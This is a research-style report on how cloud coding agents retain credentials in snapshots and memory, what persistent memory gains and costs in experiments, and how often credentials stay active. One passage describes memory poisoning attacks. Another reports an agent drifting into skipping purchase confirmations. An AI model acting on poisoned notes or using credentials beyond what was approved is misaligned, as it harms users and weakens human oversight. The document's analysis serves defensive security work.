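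Another user replied that they never share a secret where the model could read it. They let Codex write code and run the tests that need no outside service, and they run the rest on their own computer. The first developer found this sensible but was disappointed that Codex couldn't run the code it was writing, and wondered about creating separate keys for Codex and discarding them afterwards. Such keys would limit the damage from a leak, but the developer would have to remember to cancel them. The exchange shows how a reset that comes too early can push developers towards standing access, though it doesn't show how many of them grant it.

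Claude Code's cloud environments had no dedicated store for secrets as of July 2026. Anthropic advises against putting credentials in environment variables, because anyone who uses the environment can read them. For GitHub, Anthropic uses a form of credential broker, but if a customer supplies a GitHub token anyway, the token goes onto the machine unchanged.

Codex discards its cache when the customer changes a secret or an environment variable. Anthropic's list of changes that trigger a cache rebuild does not include environment variables, so if a set-up script had copied a token from a variable into a file, the old token could remain in the snapshot for up to a week after the team entered a new one. The old token would be dangerous only if the team had forgotten to revoke it.

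Developers often keep passwords and keys for local use in files named ".env.local". Cursor notes that a snapshot taken while these files are present can save them and make them available to cloud agents. It recommends using its separate secrets settings instead. One of those settings hides a secret's value from the agent's transcript and code changes, but Cursor still supplies the value to the machine as an environment variable. A program that wrote the variable to disk could therefore put the secret in the next snapshot.

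Customers can let Cursor's agents use an Amazon cloud account through a role, which is a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. The credentials expire after one hour, so any left in a month-old snapshot would be useless. But Cursor replaces missing or expired credentials whenever someone resumes the agent, so the agent regains its access. To end that access, the team has to withdraw the role's permission.

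Snapshots of running machines can also capture tokens. A copy of the disk won't include a token held only in a program's memory, but a platform that resumes a calculation midway generally has to save memory too. Keeping tokens out of files isn't enough for that kind of snapshot, so the team also has to stop the programs that hold them before saving, or revoke the tokens afterwards.

Vendors are not always clear about what they copy. Upstash, a cloud company that rents out machines called boxes for agents, has published two descriptions of its snapshot feature. One version of *Snapshots* lists API key settings among the things a snapshot captures. In the other, Upstash states that a key passed directly to the agent is not stored and that the restored box uses the key saved in the customer's account, so the agent may still regain access. Restoring a snapshot can also bring back the agent's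 files without the box's network restrictions, unless the customer supplies them again.

New agents may still start from an old snapshot after a team replaces it. A user in *Managing Cloud Agent environments* reported that Cursor had marked a new snapshot as active but kept starting new agents in the previous environment. The user noticed because a programming tool was the wrong version, but a leftover token would have given no such sign. A team can check for leftover tokens by placing a worthless but recognisable key on a machine, saving and then replacing the snapshot, and searching the next agent's machine for the key.

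## Experiments on what persistent memory gains and costs

A team that rebuilds the dependency agent's machine every Monday can still let the agent keep its notes. Whether the team should do so depends on how much the notes improve the agent's work and how often they mislead it. Researchers have tested this by running the same agents with and without memory, mostly on software repairs, web tasks and puzzles.

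### How a note reaches a later episode

The software around the model records each episode as a transcript of instructions, model output, tool calls and results. The transcripts that Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) used in *REM*, a study of software repair, were each 55,000 to 170,000 text tokens long. (Text tokens are the word fragments developers use to measure a model's input, and are unrelated to access tokens.) Most memory systems therefore store something shorter.

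Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe one procedure in *ReasoningBank*, a memory system from Google. After an episode, a language model reads the transcript and judges whether the agent succeeded. The system then extracts a few lessons, which are strategies to reuse if the agent succeeded and mistakes to avoid if it failed. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation, and the system adds it to the store without changing existing entries. The dependency agent's store might gain an entry titled "Upgrading the payment library", with the advice to run the invoice tests first.

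When the next task arrives, the software converts the task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It then searches for past experiences with similar embeddings and adds their lessons to the model's instructions before the agent starts.

On a set of shopping tasks, the judge's verdicts matched the true outcome only 72.7 per cent of the time, so some of the "strategies" came from failed attempts. In simulations, however, varying the judge's accuracy between 70 and 90 per cent made little difference to the agent's later success.

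In other systems, the agent writes its own memories. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model creates, updates and deletes files while it works, and can open them in later conversations. The customer's application performs these operations, so the customer can also delete the files. According to *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic's managed service offers memory stores that several agents can share, with permissions and audit logs. In May 2026 the company added "dreaming", which *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and curates the stored memories. An agent's notes can therefore change between episodes.

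### Measured gains

Ouyang and colleagues gave a stream of tasks to agents whose memory started empty, and compared these agents with ones that had no memory. Some tasks involved finding information or completing forms on websites. Others came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with automated tests that check whether a repair works.

*MemDev-Bench*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), used the same collection with Claude Code running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent first worked through earlier tasks from the same code repository while one of five memory systems built a store. The researchers then froze the store and had the agent attempt the target task three times. They tested 133 hard tasks, which the agent had failed at least twice in three attempts without memory, and 50 easier ones. They blocked search engines and code-hosting sites because, with open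 web access, the agent solved 93 per cent of the tasks without memory, often by finding the published fix.

In *REM*, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a summary, about 270 text tokens long, of an earlier repair. If one of its tests failed, it also saw the edits from that repair once.

| Comparison | Success without memory | Success with memory | Effort with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
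| *ReasoningBank*, web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 8.3 steps instead of 9.7 |
| *ReasoningBank*, software repair, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% | 19.8 steps instead of 21.1 |
| *MemDev-Bench*, hard tasks | 35.3% | 38.8% | About the same |
| *MemDev-Bench*, easier tasks | 94.0% | 93.5% | About the same |
| *REM*, 99 software repairs | 24.9% | 27.6% | 8.8 minutes instead of 11.9 |

The *MemDev-Bench* rows show averages across the five memory systems, using histories that mix related and unrelated tasks. The best system reached 42.6 per cent on the hard tasks when given a longer history. But the full collection has 133 hard tasks and 211 easier ones. If the 50 easier tasks in the sample are typical, the 3.5-point gain on hard tasks and the 0.5-point loss on easier ones average out to a gain of about one percentage point across the collection.

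The 2.7-point gain in *REM* is also uncertain, because a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five even if memory made no difference (p = 0.22). The savings are clearer, as cost (measured in text tokens weighted by price) fell by 17 per cent.

Agents' results vary so much between runs that small gains are hard to interpret. In *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), each of two runs without memory solved about 18 tasks that the other failed. Compared with those runs, agents with memory gained 17 to 20 tasks and lost 15 to 21. In 71 cases, an agent with memory solved a task that all four runs without memory had failed, but the agent had made helpful use of a memory in only six of those cases. Most of the helpful uses occurred on tasks that the agent could already solve reliably.

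Stronger models may not benefit from memory. *REM* repeated its test on five models, and the three weakest gained between 1 and 4.1 points from the summary. The two strongest did worse with every form of memory, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5 to 39.4 per cent. They did worse even when given the correct earlier repair, so a faulty search does not explain the loss. Each model had only one run, but the result is a reason to test a new model without memory before assuming it needs any.

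Anthropic reported a much larger improvement in 2025. On its internal set of multi-step search tasks, performance rose by 39 per cent with both the memory tool and context editing, which removes old material from the model's input during a long task. With context editing alone, it rose by 29 per cent. If both figures use the same baseline, adding the memory tool to context editing improved performance by about 8 per cent (1.39 / 1.29). AI Engineer, a conference series, notes in a talk summary that Anthropic published neither the baseline score nor the number of tasks. The tool may also have helped by keeping notes during a single long search, and a reset at the end would not remove that benefit.

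These experiments probably understate the value of some notes, because an agent repairing open-source software can find most of what it needs in the code. But the dependency agent may need to know that the finance department freezes upgrades in the last week of each quarter, which it can't work out from the code.

### How notes go wrong

*MemDev-Bench* examined failures on 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory, and found 115 in which a memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision. Most often the agent applied an old repair to the wrong component, sometimes after finding the right file. It also relied on notes whose assumptions no longer held, made larger changes than the task required, and kept following a remembered approach after finding evidence against it. The dependency agent could make a similar mistake with its note that version 4 of the payment library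 breaks the invoice tests. If version 4.1 fixes the problem, an agent that trusts the note may hold back a security update for months.

Accurate records of past successes can make an agent perform worse. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents on 134 simulated household tasks. An agent using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 72.4 per cent of them without memory, but 20.1 per cent when given full transcripts of earlier tasks. A larger Qwen model fell from 87.3 to 69.4 per cent. Adapting the memories to the current task eliminated the drop and brought the smaller model to 81.3 per cent, although that gain over no memory was not statistically significant.

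Errors can also build up when a model keeps rewriting its notes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model updated its notes after each puzzle, with the correct solution available every time. After ten rounds, it could solve only about half of the puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles together, it still solved every one after 50 rounds. Both methods used the same correct information, so the decline came from updating the notes one puzzle at a time.

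The researchers then let four newer models manage their own memory, with full freedom to inspect, revise and delete it, over 400 steps:

| Model | Score without memory | Best score with memory | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first, three of them substantially, so capable models can benefit from notes when tasks share rules the models don't already know. Only Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher at the end than it did without memory. For the others, clearing the notes at that point would have left their scores unchanged or improved them. A team could check for this decline by occasionally giving its agent a few familiar tasks with the memory switched off.

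Notes from one kind of work can also change how an agent does another. In the household simulation, Zhang and colleagues found that lessons about moving objects misled the agent when it had to clean an object before putting it down. Ding and colleagues describe research in which routine conversations gradually weakened an agent's practice of asking for confirmation. In their example, the agent eventually treats a customer's preference for fast checkout as permission to skip confirming a purchase, so it uses the same credentials more freely than before.

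Attackers can produce such changes deliberately. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) call planting false information or malicious instructions in an agent's memory "memory poisoning". They rank memory that lasts across sessions as the riskiest, followed by memory that ends with the session, then no memory. Giving the agent a new machine and a new access token doesn't protect against this if it still reads the poisoned note.

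### Clearing part of the memory

A team can choose something between keeping every note and deleting them all, such as limiting memory to one project. In *MemDev-Bench*, all the earlier tasks came from the same repository as the target task, so none of the measured gain depended on notes from other projects.

Limiting the history to related tasks did better still, with average success of 39.9 per cent on the hard tasks and 94.9 per cent on the easier ones. By the same calculation as before, the gain across the whole collection rises from about 1.0 to 2.3 points. This difference is small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers had also labelled the related tasks in advance, and a search program would make more mistakes in identifying them.

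Zhang and colleagues compared notes written afresh for each of 15 simulated science tasks with a single store of notes covering all the tasks so far. The single store led to lower scores. It also accumulated overgeneralised notes about five times as fast and useless notes about 20 times as fast.

Another option is to delete the transcript and keep a summary. In *REM*, the success rate was 24.9 per cent without memory and 26.9 per cent with only a short summary. The full method, which showed the agent the old edits once and then removed them, reached 27.6 per cent, so the summary alone preserved about three-quarters of the gain. Leaving the edits in view for the rest of the run gave 24.9 per cent, the same as no memory. These differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that removing the detailed record early did any harm. The researchers add that a short summary is less likely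 than a transcript to expose credentials or personal data.

Selective deletion has also had good results. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on puzzles under different rules for updating its notes. It scored 43.2 per cent when it rewrote notes in place, 50.0 per cent when it could only add new ones, and 64.0 per cent when it could add and delete but not rewrite. The comparison includes no run without memory, so it doesn't measure how much of any benefit from memory remains after deletion. In another test, removing one saved routine from a shopping agent's memory raised its success rate, because the routine had led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything.

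Pruning an agent's memory can also remove its benefit. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a study of memory in IBM's assistants, both runs with a full memory beat both runs without one, but used 36 per cent more text tokens per task. A reduced set of 29 guidelines did not beat the baseline by more than normal variation. On a different set of tasks, a reduced memory did improve accuracy.

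Studies disagree about whether summaries are better than complete records. In the puzzle experiment, keeping the original solutions scored 76.6 per cent, better than any set of rewritten notes. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory systems with a simple search of the original conversations. On one recall test with GPT-5.6 Luna, the search scored 90 per cent and the best memory system scored 84. In *MemDev-Bench*, full transcripts cut the number of steps by about a third but required several times as much input (about seven and a half times as much on the easier tasks with the longest history). *REM* found no improvement in success from full transcripts.

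Length may explain some of the disagreement, since a puzzle's solution is much shorter than the transcript of a software repair. Teams have a reason to keep complete records, but these are also the most likely to contain secrets. A team could store them outside the agent's environment, remove credentials, and give the agent only the passages a search finds relevant.

No published experiment appears to have measured how much of the gain from persistent memory remains when notes expire after a fixed time, or when a person must approve each note before the agent can reuse it. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 66 with forgetting it.

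### Whether continuity requires access

There is even less research on credentials. Ding and colleagues conclude that work on long-running agents usually treats credentials as configuration that a developer sets once, rather than as state with a lifecycle. They found almost no work on retiring a token when the permission behind it lapses, or on recording which credential allowed which action. Only 27 of the 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's stored state or its effects. The survey covers only one research field, and not exhaustively, and security engineers have long had standards for expiry and revocation. Still, it means that researchers have measured what agents lose when teams delete their notes, but hardly ever what they lose when teams withdraw their access.

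The memory experiments show that agents can keep memory without keeping access. *REM* ran each task in its own container, and *MemDev-Bench* rebuilt the software as it had stood at the time of each task. The agents carried text from earlier episodes into these new environments, so any benefit they got from experience did not require keeping a machine or a credential.

The dependency agent could work the same way during a three-week upgrade. It would keep its unfinished changes on a repository branch and list the tests that still fail in its notes. It would receive a new token each Monday and have none for the rest of the week. If it found that the upgrade also affected a second repository, it could note that it needs access there, and someone would have to approve that access before the next run.

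This arrangement works only if the notes contain no credentials, because otherwise keeping the notes also keeps the access. The system that issues tokens must apply the current rules and ignore any claim in the notes that somebody approved the access earlier. The agent also needs permission to read its notes, which the platform can grant at the start of each episode and withdraw at the end.

The saved information should include the actions the agent has already completed. Ding and colleagues write that when a team restores an agent from a saved point, the agent may repeat earlier requests in slightly different words. The receiving service then treats them as new and could, for example, make the same payment twice.

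Some tasks need uninterrupted access, such as an overnight data transfer. The task has not ended while the transfer is running, so the credential should last until the transfer finishes. An agent that responds to security alerts at any hour is a harder case, because nobody may be awake to approve its access. The team could approve a narrow set of permissions in advance and have the system issue a token only when an alert arrives.

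To continue a task, an agent therefore has to keep information and regain access when work resumes, but it doesn't have to hold that access in between. The experiments can't measure how much time and effort regaining access takes in practice, because a benchmark gives every agent what it needs at the start. In a company where each approval takes two days, a team will be tempted to leave the token active however good the agent's notes are.

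## Scans of credentials left active in deployed systems

Security companies scan their customers' systems and public code for credentials left in place. The results show how often access remains after its last use, although each company defines "unused" or "active" differently.

### Tokens for code repositories

In November 2026 BlueFlag Security published measurements of repository access tokens, the kind of credential the dependency agent uses to change code. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *99% of repository access tokens never expire* that 99 per cent of the tokens had no expiry date and 84 per cent allowed code changes. Of all the tokens measured, 47 per cent had gone unused for more than 90 days without being revoked.

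These groups must overlap, so at least 30 per cent of the tokens (47 + 84 + 99 − 200) were unused, permanent and able to change code. Revoking them would have interrupted no work in the previous three months.

Not all of the tokens belonged to agents, since BlueFlag pooled data from many organisations where build systems, bots and connected applications also use them. It counted each token as an identity, which contributes to its finding that non-human identities with repository access outnumber human developers eight to one. In four out of five organisations, human developers' accounts also still had administrator permissions after more than 90 days of inactivity.

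The 90-day threshold also misses much standing access. The dependency agent's token, for example, would never count as unused, because the agent uses it every Monday. The 47 per cent covers only tokens nobody used for three months, so the share that stays valid between tasks must be higher.

### Agents that have stopped running

In October 2026, Arrakis Security reported on thousands of agents in its customers' production environments over a 12-week period. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about 76 per cent of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44 per cent had not run in 180 days. Arrakis measured inactivity from each agent's last recorded run, so the 180-day figure depends on records from before the 12-week study began.

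Some of these agents may have been waiting for their next scheduled run. An agent that prepares quarterly accounts runs about every 91 days, so it passes the 60-day mark before each run. If such agents ran on evenly spread dates, about a third would look dormant on any given day, since (91 − 60) / 91 = 0.34. But quarterly work often falls on the same dates, so all of them could look dormant in a count late in the quarter. None would reach 180 days, so the 44 per cent is a better estimate of how many agents people have abandoned, although it would still include annual jobs and agents kept for emergencies.

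Arrakis also found that 19 per cent of agents used keys or tokens that never expired and were embedded in their configurations. This is consistent with BlueFlag's 99 per cent because BlueFlag counted tokens for one kind of service, whereas Arrakis counted only agents with embedded permanent credentials.

A dormant agent can be dangerous even if nobody steals its credentials. About a quarter of the dormant agents had an unsigned webhook that people outside the organisation could reach. A webhook is a web address that starts a program when it receives a request, and an unsigned one does not let the agent verify the sender. In some cases, anyone who knew the address could make the agent run with its stored access. Replacing the agent's token every hour would not prevent this if the agent got a new token each time it started.

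### Leaked secrets that still work

The longest series of measurements comes from GitGuardian, a company that searches public code on GitHub for secrets such as API keys, passwords and private keys. For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the company retested secrets it had found in public code and confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70 per cent still worked in January 2025, and just over 64 per cent in January 2026.

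These were leaked secrets of all kinds, not agent credentials, and many date from before coding agents were common. They still show how rarely people revoke a credential even when they have a strong reason to. A company might reasonably keep an idle token that only its own agent can read, but anyone can copy a key from a public repository. GitGuardian also has a free service that emails people who publish secrets, and it sent 2.5 million of these alerts in 2025. Some owners may still not know about the leak, because the person who published the secret is not always the person who can revoke it.

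A fall from 70 to 64 per cent means that only about one in twelve of the remaining secrets stopped working during 2025. Revocation seems faster soon after a leak. GitGuardian reports that 77 per cent of the valid secrets leaked in 2025 still worked, compared with 70 per cent for 2024, 66 per cent for 2023 and 64 per cent for 2022. So nearly a quarter of the 2025 secrets had already stopped working, while most secrets that survived the first year lasted several more.

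GitGuardian labels secrets that no longer work "rotated", meaning that somebody replaced them. But a credential also stops working when it expires or its owner closes the account, so the rate of deliberate revocation may be lower than the share labelled "rotated". GitGuardian also estimates that about ten per cent of the secrets that still work have little potential impact, for example because they open only a test system.

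*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, a 2026 analysis of how agents handle credentials, points out that GitGuardian's count of secrets in public code is a vendor's measurement rather than a census, and that detecting a secret does not establish that it was live. This is a good reason for caution about the company's total of 28.65 million new secrets in 2025. It matters less for the retest, which included only secrets that had worked in 2022 and checked whether they still did. However, the retest leaves out secrets that GitGuardian cannot check, including many private keys and custom tokens.

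Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger scan, which covered 224 million public repositories in a snapshot compiled for training language models. In July 2026 the company tested each candidate credential with the service that had issued it, and 543,699 still worked. The largest category was Google Cloud service account credentials, with 69,041.

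Half of the working credentials were more than 784 days old. Truffle Security dated each one by the last change to the file containing it, so some were older than they appeared. The snapshot closed on 7 August 2025, almost a year before the test, so every credential in the sample was at least 354 days old. The median therefore doesn't measure how long leaked credentials typically last. The total also includes some keys that were never secret, because Google's keys for embedding maps, which are meant to appear on web pages, look the same as its keys for paid AI models.

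*Keys on Doormats* (2026) used nine snapshots of the web to trace when each verified credential appeared on a public website and how long it stayed there. Credentials stayed for 12 months on average, with a range of one to 60 months, and the number of active credentials fell by only ten per cent in the first month. Because the study measured how long credentials remained visible, one that disappeared might have been revoked or replaced, or the site's owner might simply have removed it from the page.

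GitGuardian found credentials in collections of Docker images, which are stored file systems used to start new environments, that companies had accidentally left open to the public. About 18 per cent of the collections became inaccessible within weeks, but in several cases the credentials inside still worked. Deleting an agent's machine without revoking its token carries the same risk, because the token can still work.

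Deleting individual files is even less reliable. GitGuardian analysed data that malware had collected from 6,943 developers' computers and build servers. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including settings files and tool caches. A cleanup script that removed one copy would have left the others working, but revoking the credential would have disabled them all.

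### Servers that connect agents to tools

Agents often reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent tools for tasks such as searching a database or opening a repository. It usually needs a credential for the service those tools connect to.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers as evidence that permanent secrets remain normal for agents. Of those servers, 88 per cent required credentials, 53 per cent relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5 per cent used OAuth. A researcher at the security company Astrix published the figures in October 2025.

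According to *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), Astrix downloaded the README file, a page of instructions for users, from each of 5,205 repositories. It then had a language model decide whether each repository contained a real MCP server and what credentials the server expected. Astrix did not examine running servers. About 30 per cent of the repositories did not contain a server, so the percentages seem to describe roughly 3,600 servers.

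The model could not identify the credential type for another 26.4 per cent. If all of these servers used static keys, the share relying on them would be 79 per cent instead of 53. If they all used OAuth, its share would be 35 per cent instead of 8.5, and static keys would still be more common, but by a much smaller margin.

A README also cannot show how long a team keeps a key. Two teams might follow the same instructions to create an API key, and one might set it to expire after seven days while the other never replaces it. The analysis does show what developers encounter when they connect an agent to a tool. In most cases where the model could identify the credential type, the instructions require a credential that somebody has to remember to revoke.

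GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public MCP configuration files in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8 per cent, worked when it found them. This is the closest it comes to measuring agent credentials, but it has not published figures that track these secrets over time, as it has for secrets from 2022.

### Whose systems the companies scanned

All of these companies sell products that find or control credentials. Alongside its results, Astrix announced a free tool for storing MCP secrets and advertised a product that gives agents short-lived access. This commercial interest does not make the counts wrong, but it can affect which threshold a company emphasises. The press release published as Hackread's *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026) leads with the 60-day figure and applies it to "AI agents" in general, although Arrakis examined only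 its customers' enabled agents.

Customers of scanning companies may manage credentials better or worse than other companies do. A company might buy a scanning product because it takes more care than most, or because it has lost track of its credentials. Public code has a different bias because it includes hobby projects whose owners have no security staff and may have forgotten the project exists. But private code isn't necessarily cleaner. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 per cent of internal repositories, compared with 5.6 per cent of public ones.

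Scans that count the credentials existing at one moment have a less obvious bias, because they miss credentials that teams have already removed. Suppose 168 agents each receive a one-hour token once a week, and 99 other agents have permanent tokens. There are 168 hours in a week, so on average only one short-lived token exists at a time, alongside the 99 permanent ones. A scan that found this mix would show that 99 per cent of tokens never expire, even though 63 per cent of the agents lose their access after every run.

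Converting BlueFlag's share of tokens into a share of agents or teams requires knowing how long the other tokens last and whether the scan included tokens that had already expired. Without that information, the share does not show that most of the agents in the sample had a working reset.

Arrakis's figure has a similar problem because it covers only enabled agents. A company might have finished with 400 agents, switched off 300 of them and still be using 32 others. It would then have 132 enabled agents, of which 100, also 76 per cent, would be dormant. The 100 forgotten agents are a real risk, but the company switched off three times as many.

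### How to tell whether a team dropped a reset

The scans are good evidence that access often outlasts use. Two companies, using different definitions, found this in their customers' systems, and tests of leaked credentials with their issuers show that many remain valid for years. But a permanent token looks the same in a scan whether the team dropped its step for resetting access or never had one.

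Some commentary suggests that there was often no reset. Arrakis's chief executive told Pogorelec that in most companies nobody owns an agent that has fallen out of use, so nobody removes anything. The chief executive was offering an explanation for the scan's results, not reporting one of them.

Secrets overdue for replacement made up 60.4 per cent of the policy breaches GitGuardian found among customers of its governance product. But GitGuardian derived those policies from an industry list of risks, so an overdue secret does not show that the customer ever had its own procedure for replacing secrets.

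To find out, a researcher would have to start with teams that have a working reset and record their credentials repeatedly. The dependency agent's records would look different in each case:

| What happened | What repeated records would show |
|---|---|
| The team never had a reset | The same token from the agent's first run onwards |
| The team dropped its reset | A new token for each run until a certain date, then one token that remains |
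| The reset missed a token | New tokens that still come and go each week, alongside an older one that remains |

In September 2026, GitHub began to let large customers export part of the necessary data, a list of every credential that can access their code (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Gives Enterprises a Full Count of Who Holds the Keys*). Each entry includes the credential's owner, permissions, creation and expiry dates, and last use. Customers can retrieve the list automatically, so a company could save a copy every day.

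Daily copies would still miss most one-hour tokens, so the researcher would also need the audit log, which records what happened between copies. Each episode's start and end times would have to come from the scheduler, because the date of last use cannot show whether a task is finished. A token unused for 60 days might belong to an abandoned agent or to an upgrade waiting for approval.

Researchers could then check the dated history of the team's settings to see whether somebody had weakened the reset. If it contains no such change, the cleanup program may have failed. The study would have to run for at least a year to cover quarterly jobs and busy periods, and include teams that kept their resets. Otherwise it could show how resets end but not how often they do.

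## What practitioners say, and what studies of them show

Tracking credentials for a year would show how resets end, but asking the people who manage those credentials is quicker and can reveal reasons that scans don't record. None of the surveys and studies below covered episode-end resets specifically, so they provide only indirect evidence about them.

### Surveys of security staff

CyberArk sells tools for controlling privileged access, which lets someone change or control important systems. In January 2026 it published a survey of 500 US practitioners, including software engineers, database administrators and security architects (CyberArk, 2026). The polling firm Censuswide had questioned them the previous November. Only 1 per cent said their organisation had fully implemented a modern just-in-time model for privileged access, and 91 per cent said at least half of their organisation's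 privileged access was always on.

The 1 per cent figure covers only organisations that have "fully" implemented just-in-time access. It excludes an organisation that uses it for 19 systems out of 20, so the share that uses it to some extent must be higher. Up to 9 per cent could have made most of their privileged access temporary.

Two other answers concern why teams keep access. In an access review, somebody checks who has access and whether they still need it, and 66 per cent of respondents said that traditional reviews delay projects. Sixty-three per cent said that employees in their organisations bypass controls to move faster, but this figure doesn't measure how often they do so. At least 29 per cent must have given both answers (66 + 63 − 100). The compliance budget predicts that bypassing is more common where reviews cause delays, but CyberArk doesn't report whether it is.

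Forty-five per cent of the respondents apply the same privileged access controls to AI agents as to people, although agents don't resign or change jobs.

A survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asked about rotation, which means replacing a credential with a new one and cancelling the old one. Rotation is a weaker measure than a reset because the new credential keeps working between tasks. The survey covered more than 500 security professionals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, and about 85 per cent of them worked in the United States. Sponsors helped pay for the survey, but SANS states that they had no part in its design or analysis.

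More organisations seem to rotate machine credentials every 90 days than news coverage suggests. The coverage reported that 92 per cent fail to do so, but *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (SANS Institute, 2026) reports that 92 per cent fail to rotate "the majority" of these credentials that often. Even this seems too strong. *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) reports that 8 per cent rotate more than three-quarters of their machine credentials every 90 days, and 59 per cent rotate fewer than half. Another 15 per cent don't know, according to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*. If these groups don't overlap, the remaining 18 per cent rotate between half and three-quarters, which means about a quarter of organisations rotate at least half. The 92 per cent would then be everyone except the 8 per cent who rotate more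 than three-quarters.

### Static credentials and AI incidents

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) compares organisations' credentials with their record of incidents. Teleport, which sells an alternative to static credentials, commissioned telephone interviews in December 2025 with 205 people responsible for infrastructure security at organisations with at least 500 employees. Of these, 67 per cent reported "high utilization" of static credentials, such as passwords, API keys and long-lived tokens. Teleport's wording covers an organisation's credentials in general, not only those its AI systems use.

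Of the organisations with high reliance on static credentials, 67 per cent reported an AI-related incident, compared with 47 per cent of those with low reliance. These rates appear to include suspected incidents. The high-reliance group also made up 67 per cent of all organisations, so the weighted average of the two rates is 0.67 × 67 + 0.33 × 47 ≈ 60 per cent. That is close to the 59 per cent of all organisations that had a confirmed or suspected incident, and well above the 35 per cent that had a confirmed one.

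The gap is probably not due to chance alone. With about 137 organisations in one group and 68 in the other, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 6 to 34 percentage points. But the gap is a correlation, and Teleport's other results suggest several ways it could have arisen even if static credentials caused no incidents.

Industry is one possible explanation for the gap in incident rates between the high-reliance and low-reliance groups. The incident rate was 84 per cent in financial services and 79 per cent in software, but 40 per cent in retail. Teleport thinks the leading industries have gone further in adopting AI. A bank that runs many agents would have more credentials of every kind and more occasions for something to go wrong. But if the incident rate depended only on industry, at 80 per cent in finance and software and 40 per cent everywhere else, those two industries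 would have to make up about 68 per cent of the high-reliance group and only 18 per cent of the low-reliance group to produce the whole gap. That is a large imbalance, so industry more plausibly explains part of the gap than all of it.

Differences in how hard organisations look for problems could explain some of the remaining link between static credentials and incidents. Those that look harder will find more of both. An incident can also set off a search that turns up old keys. Organisations that felt confident about their AI deployments had a 72 per cent incident rate, compared with 33 per cent for the others, but their confidence probably didn't cause the incidents.

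The breadth of access may matter more than its duration. Organisations that gave AI systems more access than the systems needed had a 76 per cent incident rate, compared with 17 per cent for those that did not. This gap is three times as wide as the one for static credentials, though it is also a correlation. Teleport suggests that static credentials lead to excessive permissions. If so, replacing a permanent token with an hourly one that has the same permissions might prevent few incidents. Respondents worried most often about an AI system confidently applying a wrong configuration, which an agent can do before an hourly token expires.

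### How developers handle secrets

Academic researchers have watched developers at work and asked them open questions. These studies have smaller and older samples than the surveys, but they describe developers' reasons in more detail. Most are about secrets and secret management tools, which store secrets in one protected place.

In *It Should Be Easy but*, Neil, Mungara and colleagues (2025) observed 21 computer science master's students trying a secrets management tool that was new to them. All but one had managed secrets in a job or internship. Each student used Doppler, HashiCorp Vault Secrets or Infisical, and had 30 minutes for each of two tasks. The first was to remove a secret from a Python program, store it in the tool and retrieve it from the command line. The second, which required a single command, was to run the program with the tool supplying the secret at runtime.

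All 21 students finished the first task, in 11 minutes on average. Only 18 finished the second, which averaged 16 minutes with each of the three failures counted as 30 minutes. In the second task, 16 students searched elsewhere or tried a workaround rather than staying on the route the tool's documentation recommended, compared with eight in the first.

The documentation caused most of the trouble. Seventeen students said the way it covered the command had made the second task harder. The examples often used other programming languages, and one student didn't realise that the last two words of an example were a placeholder for the user's own program. Two of the tools had a Python example, but not where students expected it.

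This effort goes into learning the tool, which a developer does once, rather than into each reset. No student had to revoke or renew anything. But a developer who gives up at this stage and pastes a permanent token into a settings file creates standing access on the first day. The study therefore helps explain why many teams never had a reset, more than why some drop one.

Krause, Klemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Pushed by Accident*, asked developers who work with shared code repositories how they handle secrets. They surveyed 109 developers in autumn 2021 and, the following summer, interviewed 14 developers who had experienced a leaked secret. Almost all the interviewees complained about the time and cost of adopting a secret management tool, including training colleagues and rewriting existing code. About half found maintenance a challenge. The researchers report that developers try to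 bypass protections that slow them down. One interviewee described a person who worked "off the books" in a repository outside the organisation.

Only six of the 109 survey respondents named short-lived or regularly rotated secrets as a way to prevent leaks, though the question was open, so others may have used them without thinking to mention it. Fifty-nine named renewing or revoking a secret after a leak, although some were describing what they would do if one happened. All 14 interviewees had faced a real leak, and three of them had neither revoked nor replaced the secret. Several interviewees complained that the response procedure was complicated and that they had never used it before. Revoking an agent's token every week would give a team practice in doing it.

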